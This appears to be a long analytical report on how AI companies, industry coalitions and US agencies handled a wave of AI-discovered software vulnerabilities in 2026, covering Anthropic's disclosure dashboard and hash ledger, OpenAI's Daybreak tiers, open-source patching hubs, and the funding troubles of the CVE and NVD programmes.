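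Anthropic has not always kept to the old 90-day timetable for publishing vulnerabilities. In June Garrity counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication. In November the company acknowledged that it had still not published some high and critical flaws after their deadline, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. The delay probably protected some users, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers at least as much as it helps defenders. But a deadline puts little pressure on a slow vendor if the finder regularly lets it pass.

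### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI began with Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked who a user was before relaxing a model's restrictions on security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a broader programme of the same name, which combines models, a coding agent called Codex, a scanning and repair product called Codex Security, and a network of partner companies. The programme is meant to help customers list their software, find and validate flaws, and prove that the fixes work.

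OpenAI expanded Daybreak on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). It added two tiers, Blue and Red, and a model named GPT-5.6-Cyber, which more readily carries out authorized vulnerability research. Only approved users can access the model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

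| Programme | Tier | Who can apply or join | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work |
| | Red Team | Organisations only | The above, plus authorized simulated attacks |
| | Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government, including Glasswing's members | Tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids, with the fewest restrictions |
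| OpenAI's Daybreak | Blue | Approved defenders, including every government body that OpenAI has verified | Advanced defensive work |
| | Red | Approved users, on request | Vulnerability research, testing exploits and simulated attacks |

The two companies have ended up with similar designs. Both grant more freedom to users they know more about, and both treat attacking a system, even with its owner's permission, as riskier than defending one. However, Glasswing began with some of the world's largest technology companies and then expanded to other organisations, while OpenAI has put more of its publicity and money into operators that could not otherwise afford its models.

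On 3 September OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion commitment. The money is for water systems, electricity providers, local governments and other essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* lists training, technical support and partnerships as well as subsidized use of the models. Like Anthropic's $100 million, much of this is a discount on the company's own product, so it may cost OpenAI well under $1 billion.

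About a week later OpenAI said it would approve every verified government body for Blue access at half the commercial price. Red access costs the full price. Later that month OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025.

### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software. These are separate from the flaws that Glasswing partners find in their own code. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November gave these counts for the preceding year:

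| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside firms, which reproduce the fault, judge its severity and write the report. The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates and judged 94.2% of those to be valid. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the programme gives priority to findings that look serious, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample.

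The firms count a flaw as valid if it is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, perhaps because attackers cannot reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the figure only one proxy for the programme's effect and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to show progress.

Anthropic sent the other reports without this independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for raw findings. These make up almost two thirds of the 5,087 reports, and the dashboard carries a warning that they may contain false positives. The reports went to 680 projects. When the dashboard first appeared, Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, told other developers that the word "disclosed" could be misunderstood. He explained that Anthropic had reported these findings to maintainers, but that most of the details were still secret (Coopersmith,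 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

Maintainers had acknowledged about 71% of the reports and patched 12.4%. The patched share will probably rise, because many reports were recent and Anthropic may miss a fix that comes without a public advisory. It does not measure whether users have installed the patches, because a patch counts as soon as the original project releases it.

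About 28,000 candidates had not been sent to a firm or a maintainer. Many of them may be wrong, trivial or repeated, but others are presumably dangerous. The firms had also confirmed many flaws that nobody had yet reported. Anthropic blames the backlog on a shortage of human capacity. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly, and it tries to agree on a pace before sending a large batch to one project. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were founding members of Akrites, an industry hub meant to take on some of this work.

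Even a single finder can create duplicates. Three of the totals on Anthropic's dashboard fell between October and November. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many of the findings it had reported because they duplicated its other findings. Maintainers had presumably received some flaws twice from the company.

### How a hash commits the company to a secret

Anthropic uses a cryptographic hash to show that it has found a flaw without telling attackers what the flaw is. A hash is a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, and changing even a comma produces a completely different one.

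For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic prepares a document in a fixed format. The document contains the project's name, the flaw's location, a technical description, the steps for reproducing the flaw, the severity ratings known at that point and a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic then hashes the document with the standard function SHA-3-512 and publishes the resulting 128 characters in a public ledger. An attacker who reads the ledger learns almost nothing, because there is no practical way to reconstruct a long and unpredictable document from those characters.

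Once Anthropic has told the maintainers, it adds the discovery date, severity ratings and report status to the ledger entry. After the disclosure window closes, it names the project and normally publishes the original document. Anyone can then hash that document and compare the result with the hash in the ledger. If the two match, Anthropic has not changed the text since it published the hash, because no known computer can find a second document with the same hash. Anthropic could not, for example, quietly lower the original severity rating after a maintainer disagreed with it.

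A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real, or that Anthropic sent the report when it says it did. The commitment dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from the company's records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. Only a saved copy of the ledger can prove how long Anthropic has held a finding. The ledger is also incomplete by design. In November it had 7,349 entries, while the models had produced almost 38,000 candidates. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the withdrawal.

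### VulnCheck's audit

In September VulnCheck compared the ledger with the dashboard. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard had 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed only 202 as fixed. The totals for CVE records and GitHub advisories also varied between lists. Garrity suspected that Anthropic was using AI to prepare the ledger without reviewing it enough.

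VulnCheck sells information that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. It benefits if customers distrust raw counts of AI findings, and Garrity's post ends by inviting readers to try the company's product. But the figures come from public records, so Anthropic or anyone else could have pointed out any errors.

Publication delays may explain part of the gap. Anthropic says some identifiers are missing from its lists because the disclosure window is still open or the body that assigned them has not yet published them. Similarly, a patch could be available for several weeks before Anthropic reveals the flaw it found. The company doesn't seem to have said whether such delays account for all 219 missing fixes.

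Garrity also noticed that the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones, and doubted the claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were valid. This comparison is less convincing because Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn both when it retracts a finding and when it edits the details and gives them a new hash. The claim also counts duplicates as valid. Garrity's point about the 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is more convincing, since somebody else had found or fixed those flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

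The severity ratings matter more because they determine whose work is delayed. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says this is because maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot access when it rates a finding.

Anthropic adds that the outside firms take this context into account. That should make the firms' ratings resemble the maintainers', but they closely match Claude's. The firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 88% of the 1,868 findings in the November table, and each side placed about three quarters of the findings in the top two levels. The firms were stricter only about the "critical" rating, agreeing with 170 of the 302 that Claude gave. The comparison is rough because the November table and the September audit cover different findings, but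 it suggests that an outside firm's review gives maintainers a more reliable guide to whether a flaw is real than to how urgent it is.

Garrity wanted Anthropic to publish the inputs behind each rating, such as whether an attacker needs a password and whether the attack works over the internet. A maintainer could then see where an assessment went wrong.

### Schneier's objection and the unreleased findings

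The security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that something about the data seemed "fishy". His main objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) was that Anthropic would not release the details and expected people to trust it. He also rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

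In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the reports were still well within the 90 days, it was probably missing fixes that maintainers had released without an advisory, and the maintainers already had more work than they could handle. It withheld details because publishing them would put users who had not yet installed patches at risk, and any responsible finder has to do the same for a while. These reasons were plausible in May, but they are less satisfactory for flaws that have been waiting since spring.

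The ledger now partly addresses Schneier's criticism. After leaving it unchanged for three months, Anthropic updated it in August, October and November, filling some of the gaps that critics had pointed out. In June, Garrity could not find CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicized at Glasswing's launch, but the November dashboard includes it.

There is no comparable public record of the partners' 129,000 findings, so readers cannot tell how many were duplicates, how many came from one or two partners, or how many the partners have fixed. Partners could publish hashes or totals without exposing their products, as Anthropic does for open-source code. Until they do, Schneier's criticism applies to the large majority of Glasswing's reported findings.

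### Government access before other partners

President Trump's June order, which also created Gold Eagle, gives the government a role in these programmes. Section 3 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to work with other agencies on two tasks by 1 August. The first, according to the text in the Federal Register, is a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

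The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for companies that develop such models. A company can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

Those 30 days come before the restricted release, so under the framework a model like Mythos would go first to the government, then to the chosen defenders, and last, if at all, to the public. The government could use the time to measure the danger and protect its own systems. Banks and power companies would have to wait, while attackers could already be using another model. The order leaves the conditions of government use to separate requirements, including confidentiality and limits on what officials may do with the model.

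A company can refuse, and Section 3 rules out using the framework to require a licence or approval for releasing a model. Refusing may still be difficult for a company that depends on good relations with the US government, which has other means of pressure, such as ordering models offline, as it did in June.

Choosing partners jointly has advantages because the government and the company know different things. The government may know that a foreign intelligence service is preparing to attack a certain industry, or that an applicant has links to such a service. The company knows more about its model and how customers misuse it. Anthropic's joint vetting for its Specialized tier looks like the arrangement in the order, though the Reuters report did not connect the two. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published the vetting criteria or a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

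### Who is left out

Anthropic's test in June favoured software on which huge numbers of people depend. This is a sensible way to use a scarce model, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation's projects fix a flaw, a small hospital can install the patch without joining Glasswing. But a water utility serving 20,000 people would have no chance of meeting such a test, and its control system may contain old or custom-built software that no partner has reason to examine. Such operators have long lacked the money, staff and time for security, as Axios pointed out when OpenAI announced its subsidy.

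The order anticipated this problem by telling CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Both companies now have their own schemes too. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program sends engineers to operators along with its models, and OpenAI takes applications for its credits from infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that filling in the form guarantees neither money nor access. An operator without a security team will get little from credits alone, because somebody still has to check the findings and change the system.

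Independent researchers can join Anthropic's Defense tier only if they have already reported vulnerabilities, which is a reasonable test of good faith but excludes beginners. The Red Team tier accepts only people who belong to an organisation. Open-source maintainers have an easier route. They can apply to the Defense tier, have OSS Scanner search their code for free, or apply for six months of free access to Claude. However, the scanner gives them more reports to sort, as curl's developers found.

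Organisations outside the United States depend on decisions made partly by the US government. Anthropic's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and the company said it wanted to go much further. But the US government has a say over each member of the top tier, and a European grid operator has no government with an equivalent say to represent it.

Restricting access reduces some risks, because every additional user has an account that criminals could steal, and even a vetted employee can misuse the model. However, Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. The wider tiers opened in October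 have begun to reduce this shortfall, but many smaller defenders may still be attacked with such a model before they have access to one.

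## Industry hubs for fixing open-source software

Companies that used Mythos and similar models found many flaws in open-source code that they ran but did not maintain. Quincy Castro, chief information security officer at the software security company Chainguard, told Infosecurity Magazine that two large US banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, had told Chainguard they were finding more of these flaws than they could fix. Between May and July 2026, companies and foundations announced at least five joint projects to protect open-source software from AI-assisted attackers. Four of them, Akrites, Athena, Lightwell and OSERA, are hubs that arrange fixes.

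Akrites offers each fix to the original project, which can then release it to everyone. The other three also repair old versions that the original developers may have stopped supporting, and their members or customers usually get the repaired copies first.

### Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced Akrites on 25 June with 19 founding members, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, and the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reported that each member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee at one of three levels. Akrites does not seem to publish the fees. Under the staffing rule, the founders would supply between 19 and 190 engineers in total. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux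 Foundation, provided the initial funding.

Reports come, each with a suggested patch, from members, AI tools and other programmes such as Project Glasswing. Christopher Robinson, who is Akrites' chief technology officer as well as OpenSSF's chief security architect, described the remaining steps to Infosecurity Magazine:

1. A shared response team sorts the reports using lists of priorities that members define. Reports from Athena or Lightwell, for example, go ahead of others.
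2. The team runs the exploit to confirm the flaw and tests the suggested patch.
3. AI models help the team find reports that describe the same flaw.
4. The team sets an embargo that follows the original project's own policy. For a minor flaw in curl, that policy has since October meant no embargo at all.
5. Engineers contact the maintainers and submit the patch for review.
6. Akrites publishes the details once the maintainers have accepted the patch and the embargo has ended.

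Everyone can use the resulting fix, but members influence which flaws the team handles first.

Robinson estimated in August that 30% of reports are duplicates. Merging them would reduce the number of reports maintainers receive, but Akrites can merge only the reports that finders send to it. Maintainers may still receive duplicates from finders who write to them directly.

Akrites plans to open-source its platform, which builds on VINCE. In August the team was preparing a security audit and a trial with real and invented reports. Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September.

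Akrites does not appear to have announced that this happened. Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*, a web page with updates to 5 November, still described Akrites as "spinning up" its response team. OpenSSF's *Bridges of Prague* (2026), a conference report from later that month, called it newly launched. The team may already be working with maintainers in private, since it treats confidentiality as essential, but there seems to be no public count of the fixes it has delivered.

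### Athena

Chainguard launched Athena in mid-June with BNY, JPMorganChase, Cisco, Cloudflare and several other companies. More than two dozen organisations now take part. Members pool the flaws they find, and Chainguard repairs the affected libraries in private.

A coalition member submits a finding through an encrypted portal and decides what to share, with whom and how long the embargo should last, according to CX Today's *Athena Coalition Aims to Keep AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Out of Customer-Facing Systems*. Chainguard merges duplicates, traces when the flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version still contains it. It then writes a fix and rebuilds the library. Members can download the rebuilt copy for 30 days before Chainguard discloses the flaw. Members who submit findings also receive anonymized information drawn from everyone's submissions.

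Security and network companies in the coalition get more detail so they can block attacks on unpatched systems. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* explains how the company chooses what to send them. Each partner writes a document listing the software it cares about, the kinds of flaw it can guard against and how much notice it needs. A Chainguard employee checks the document, and software then matches new flaws against it. A company that filters web traffic, for example, might use the information to stop requests that would trigger the flaw.

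If the newest version of the library contains the flaw, Chainguard passes the finding to Akrites, which is meant to get the fix into the original project. If only older versions contain it, Chainguard handles the disclosure and publishes the patch files for everyone.

Chainguard has published several figures:

| Date in 2026 | Chainguard's figure |
|---|---|
| Mid-June | 2,000 patches across 500 projects |
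| Early July | More than 40,000 vulnerabilities processed, 42% of them high or critical |
| November | 21,175 "validated zero days" |

Help Net Security reported the June figure in *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026). A zero-day is a flaw that attackers could use before a public fix exists. The November total is lower than July's, probably because it leaves out findings that Chainguard rejected, merged or had not yet checked, but the company does not seem to have explained the difference. Chainguard sells the repaired libraries, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, and "processed" could mean little more than logging a submission.

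The number of patches is also hard to compare with the number of flaws, because Chainguard fixes flaws in batches and one patch may cover several. In July, Chainguard expected the first group of fixes to start going to maintainers that month, but it announced the start of disclosures on 28 September.

### Lightwell

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell in late May and said they would commit $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it, according to Techzine's *IBM and Red Hat invest 5 billion*. That is about $250,000 per engineer, which would probably pay for no more than a year or two of full-time work, so many of the engineers may be working on it only part-time. The early adopters were eleven banks and payment companies, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa.

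The main service, Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier, is for customers that have already used a model such as Mythos to find flaws in the exact software versions they run. When a customer reports a flaw, Red Hat checks it and writes a backport, consulting the original project so that the fix is technically acceptable there. Red Hat then builds the corrected package on its own machines and signs it digitally, so the customer can confirm that it came from Red Hat and that nobody has altered it since.

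Premier began with financial companies. Red Hat expected to admit new members around October and plans to extend the service later to government, healthcare and telecommunications. Lightwell Network, the less restrictive service, gives subscribers a steady supply of signed packages, each with its source code and a list of its components. In August IBM offered it free to more than 185 research universities and 100 large non-governmental organisations and think tanks, but a small water utility would not qualify.

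The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos* described Lightwell as "exactly what Red Hat has always done", which is to backport fixes, protect customers first and improve the wider ecosystem over time. But Lightwell extends that work to independent libraries outside Red Hat's own products. IBM and Red Hat do not seem to have published how many reports they have received or backports they have delivered.

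### OSERA

Banks often run the same old versions of the same Java frameworks, so if each bank pays for its own backport, several pay for the same work. The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) is meant to let them pay for it once. FINOS, the Linux Foundation's financial services arm, announced on 26 June that it intends to form the alliance (Linux Foundation, *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA*, 2026). FINOS lists Citi, Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, NatWest and Royal Bank of Canada among the alliance's supporters.

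In a pilot, the company Moderne repaired four widely used Java frameworks. Banks downloaded the patches through their existing network gateways, according to Compare the Cloud's *Six global banks complete open source security pilot*. The banks did not have to change their development tools, which made the patches much easier to adopt. Under the full scheme, members set priorities together, and contractors support each backport for 12 or 24 months with agreed response times.

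Moderne now sells the same service to any company, starting with more than 60 patches that banks validated during the pilot. A hospital could therefore buy a patch that the banks helped to test, but it would have no say in which library the alliance repairs next.

NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, announced in July, has more members than any of these hubs. It aims to develop and share open tools for securing AI agents and the software around them, but it does not run a repair service. Its first product is a proposed set of guidelines for sharing lessons from incidents involving agents. Asked about the alliance's goal, Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that he was still waiting for NVIDIA and the head of the Linux Foundation "to work that out".

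### A bank's flaw in an old version

Suppose a bank uses version 2.3 of a Java library, released in 2021, while the current version is 5.0. The bank's AI model finds a serious flaw in 2.3. The library's developers had removed the faulty code from 5.0 while tidying up, without realising it was dangerous.

Such a flaw probably has no CVE record. Most scanning tools look for CVE records, so other users of version 2.3 would get no warning. Chainguard says a large share of the flaws Athena handles are of this kind.

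| Hub | What the bank gets | When a non-member can be protected |
|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Probably no fix for 2.3, because Akrites works with the original project and promises a last-resort fix only for the latest version | At any time, by moving to 5.0, but without a warning the user has no reason to hurry |
| Athena | A repaired 2.3, 30 days before disclosure | On disclosure day, with a patch file that the user must apply and build |
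| Lightwell | A signed backport for 2.3 | No published date; it depends on the original project accepting the backport, or on the user subscribing and finding it in Lightwell Network |
| OSERA | A backport whose cost the member banks share | When OSERA gets the fix into the original project or publishes its own version, or sooner if Moderne sells it |

Athena has the clearest timetable. If Chainguard finishes the repaired library on 1 March, members can install it that day, and the patch becomes public on 31 March. Companies that pay for Chainguard Libraries, its catalogue of rebuilt packages, also get the repaired library on 31 March. Everyone else has to find out about the patch, apply it and test the result, which could take a small company weeks. Chainguard also publishes a machine-readable record of the flaw, so scanners can flag old copies even when the flaw has no CVE record.

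Now suppose 5.0 also contains the flaw. All four hubs intend to get the fix into the original project, and anyone running 5.0 can upgrade once the maintainers release version 5.1. But a non-member that cannot move off 2.3 may be worse off than before, because attackers can work out the flaw from the public fix and use it against 2.3, for which the non-member still has no patch.

JPMorganChase must also choose which hub to tell about a flaw, since it belongs to Akrites and Athena and is an early adopter of Lightwell. Two hubs that receive reports of the same flaw could write different patches for the same version, one of the problems Akrites' founders wanted to end. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that there would be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". The hubs do not seem to have published one.

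### Paying members come first

The main objection to private hubs is that paying customers get protection first, even though volunteers wrote much of the software. At Akrites' launch, Mehran Farimani, who runs the security company RapidFort, warned against dividing the ecosystem behind "proprietary walls". RapidFort competes with Chainguard, so his warning was partly a sales argument, but some customers share the concern. Citi and Morgan Stanley signed FINOS's *Guiding Principles*, which favour open fixes that users can move between suppliers over closed fixes from a single supplier.

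A private patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Someone who has both the public library and the repaired copy can compare them to find the faulty code. Akrites' *Open Letter* warns that attackers can use AI to do this quickly with public patches. The same method works on a private patch if an attacker obtains one, perhaps by breaking into a member's build server.

The letter also argues that every additional party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. Chainguard signed it, yet Athena gives repaired copies or technical details to more than two dozen organisations before disclosure. Chainguard fixes flaws in batches, which may make each one harder to identify, though probably not by much if the attacker has a good AI model.

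The hubs' best reply is that members pay for work that nobody else funds. Volunteers rarely support a version from five years ago, so without a hub, users of version 2.3 might never get a patch. Even current versions often went unfixed. In June, Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the security company Endor Labs, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated open-source flaws found in recent months had a patch. In July, Chainguard said that about 6% of one large programme's findings had reached the original projects. There is also a precedent for giving paying customers early access, since curl's support customers receive some fixes before a release.

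This is a good reason to charge for backports, but it does not fully explain the 30-day wait. Once Chainguard has written a patch, giving it to everyone would cost very little. The wait gives members time to install the patch before attackers can study it, and it gives companies a reason to join. Non-members may accept the wait for an old version, because they would otherwise have no patch at all. But the wait hides less from attackers than it appears to when they can already see the fix in the newer public code.

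The arrangement is worse for non-members when the flaw is in the current version, because the maintainers might have been able to release a fix for everyone within days. In Chainguard's account of Athena, the hand-over to Akrites comes last, after members have received the repaired copy and the security partners have been warned. If maintainers hear nothing until then, non-members could be exposed for up to a month to a flaw that the maintainers would have fixed. Chainguard could reduce this delay by telling responsive maintainers about the flaw at the start.

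Chainguard also replies that its partners protect non-members, because they can block attacks before disclosure without any action by the user. It gives the example of a rural water plant. The plant would benefit if its traffic passed through a partner's network or it used a partner's security product, and if the attack had a recognizable pattern and could not bypass the filter. By Chainguard's count, 86% of the flaws submitted to Athena by July were reachable over a network, so filtering could help in many cases. Chainguard does not seem to have published how many attacks or systems the filters have covered.

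In *Introducing OSERA*, slides from Morgan Stanley and Moderne, Katz and Baran accept that private fixes help but argue for an open way of working around them. However, OSERA's first patches went into a members-only repository.

### Projects with no maintainer

Robinson estimates that 16% to 40% of open-source projects are abandoned but still in use. A hub can write a good patch for one of these projects and have nobody to send it to. Chainguard thought that even well-run disclosure under serious time pressure might reach half of all projects "at best".

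Akrites has promised to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that nobody maintains. Chainguard says Akrites would look after the package, release a fix for the current version and handle disclosures until a real maintainer returned. The launch announcement limits the promise to packages with no active maintainer, but some developers feared that Akrites would take over any project that was too slow to fix its flaws.

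That condition leaves room for dispute. curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, but they had not abandoned curl. A volunteer who ignores automated emails may still write code every weekend. Akrites does not seem to have published how long a maintainer must be silent, or how someone who returns could challenge its decision.

Users must also be able to get the fix. Developers usually download libraries from a public registry, where normally only the existing owner can publish under a library's name. If the owner has disappeared, Akrites has to persuade the registry to transfer the name. Otherwise it must publish the fix under a new name, and existing users will not receive it automatically. Sonatype, which runs the main Java registry, is a founding member of Akrites and could make this easier for Java libraries.

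Robinson has also made it a personal mission to find new maintainers for abandoned projects. These maintainers need careful vetting. In 2024, developers learned that someone had spent about two years gaining the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, and then planted a backdoor in it. An engineer from a known Akrites member is less likely to do this than an anonymous volunteer, but the member company may reassign that engineer once its own products no longer use the project.

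### Whether the hubs can do this at scale

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which had not joined any of the hubs, told Infosecurity Magazine that it was much easier "to spin up a community project and promote it" than to coordinate disclosure at scale. He wanted to see public evidence of disclosures and of how well researchers could report flaws.

The record so far mostly supports him. Athena has produced patches and begun disclosures, though about two months later than planned. OSERA has tested patches inside banks. The largest promises are harder to check. Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that Akrites had built its system to handle tens of thousands of reports and could produce "dozens to hundreds of new patches a day". At 100 a day, Akrites would take about a week to match the 629 patches that Anthropic's dashboard recorded in a year for the company's findings.

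Maintainers would still have to review those patches. A tested patch saves them time, but they need to check that it does not break anything and that they can support it later. If Akrites sends patches faster than maintainers can review them, the backlog will move from its platform to the maintainers. Akrites could avoid this by agreeing on a pace with each project, as Anthropic tries to do, but it would produce far fewer patches than its software allows.

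The work also has to continue after public attention fades. Robinson recalled that after famous flaws such as OpenSSL's Heartbleed in 2014, people got frightened, worked together on a fix and then "moved on". OSERA's contracts at least specify how long someone will support each backport. Akrites depends on members continuing to lend engineers they could use elsewhere.

Akrites' founders said they would measure success by how many patches users install, not by how many Akrites publishes. To count installations, a hub would need information from the companies and public bodies that use the software, including many non-members. None of the hubs appears to have published such a count.

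## The public vulnerability records that both sides depend on

Government and industry coordinators rely on the same public records, which two US programmes produce. The CVE programme publishes the basic record of each known flaw. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, adds severity scores and lists of affected products. Work on the NVD almost stopped in 2024, and the CVE programme came within about a day of stopping in 2025. Both times the immediate cause was trouble with a government contract.

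### Who does the work

MITRE operates the CVE programme, and the Department of Homeland Security and CISA sponsor it, but other organisations assign most of the CVE numbers. By the end of March 2026 there were 502 CVE Numbering Authorities, including software companies, open-source projects such as curl, and security researchers. The CVE list then held about 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

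The French open-source company XWiki joined them on 2 December. *XWiki et CryptPad* (LorinaB, 2026) explains that the company previously had to ask another authority for each number, and that the delays made it harder to publish a fix and its advisory together.

Companies also help govern the CVE Program. Its board includes employees of Microsoft, Red Hat, Broadcom and GitHub, as well as officials from CISA and NIST, according to the attendance list in *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

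| Task | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering and describing flaws | More than 500 numbering authorities | Mostly the authorities themselves |
| Running the central list | MITRE | CISA |
| Adding scores and affected products (NVD) | NIST's contractors | NIST; CISA paid about half in the 2023 fiscal year |
| Adding scores and advice on urgency (Vulnrichment) | CISA's contractors | CISA |

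### What scanners need from the NVD

The NVD copies each new CVE record within about an hour of publication. Analysts then "enrich" it with further details. They spend an estimated 80% of their enrichment time scoring severity and listing the affected products, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

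Scanners depend most on the product lists. Vendors write product names in different ways, so NIST keeps a dictionary of standard names that software can read. For example, it files curl under the vendor name "haxx". A hospital's scanner lists the programs and versions on each computer and compares them with the NVD's entries. If nobody has yet listed the products that a new flaw affects, the scanner may find no match, and the hospital may wrongly conclude that it is safe. CISA stopped producing these lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long, leaving NIST as the only government source.

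Severity scores are less dependable. The inspector general had two of three specialists score each flaw in a random sample. The two made identical choices on only eight of 69 flaws, or 12%. This was a strict test, since two people can disagree on a detail and still reach similar scores. Still, the result suggests that the disagreement between curl, Red Hat and Debian over a single flaw was fairly ordinary.

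### Two contract crises

In January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor that analysed flaws for the NVD. The contractor could no longer bid for the renewal of its contract, which was open only to small businesses. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but they had no replacement when the contract ran out in February 2024. CISA had also ended its contribution, which had been nearly $3.8 million the year before, and the analysis almost stopped.

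NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. Meeting that deadline required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, and NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

CISA responded to the stoppage by starting its own programme, Vulnrichment. CISA and NIST did not coordinate, although they used the same contractor. The inspector general found at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies had done the same task for the same flaw, which cost NIST about $200,000. That sum is trivial, but the agencies were duplicating work while thousands of flaws had received no analysis.

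In April 2025, MITRE warned that its funding for the CVE programme was about to expire and that it would add no new records after 16 April, though existing ones would stay online, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). MITRE's Yosry Barsoum expected a lapse to harm national databases, security products, incident response and critical infrastructure. At the last minute, CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

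CISA and MITRE described the cause differently. Hartman, then a senior CISA official, wrote that there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". MITRE's Barsoum thanked the agency for having "identified incremental funding". In either account, CISA's handling of a single contract nearly stopped a service used worldwide.

The immediate danger to the CVE programme's funding has passed. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and sources said the programme appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). In January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". But even board members could not see the terms, according to daily.dev's summary of the CSO report, published under the same title (2026). Outsiders therefore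 have to rely on CISA's assurance that the money is secure.

### The CVE Foundation and the European alternatives

During the crisis, members of the CVE board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the programme. The Energy Central commentary *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* claimed that the foundation had lined up more than enough money to replace a contract worth about $40 million. The foundation does not seem to have published its funders, so this is hard to check. CISA kept the contract.

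The European Union launched its own vulnerability database through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, giving Europeans a public source outside the United States. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that the database is based on CVE numbers. If the CVE programme stopped issuing them, the European database would need another way to label new flaws.

ENISA has gained more influence by working inside the CVE programme. It became a numbering authority in 2024 and later a "root", a body that recruits, trains and supports other authorities. By August 2026 it was responsible for 20 organisations, eight of which had come under MITRE, according to Bada (2026), in *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*. In December it became the third top-level root, after CISA and MITRE, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported. European vendors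 now depend less on US bodies for CVE numbers. But ENISA's promotion does not appear to have changed who pays MITRE to run the central list, so another contract failure could still affect them.
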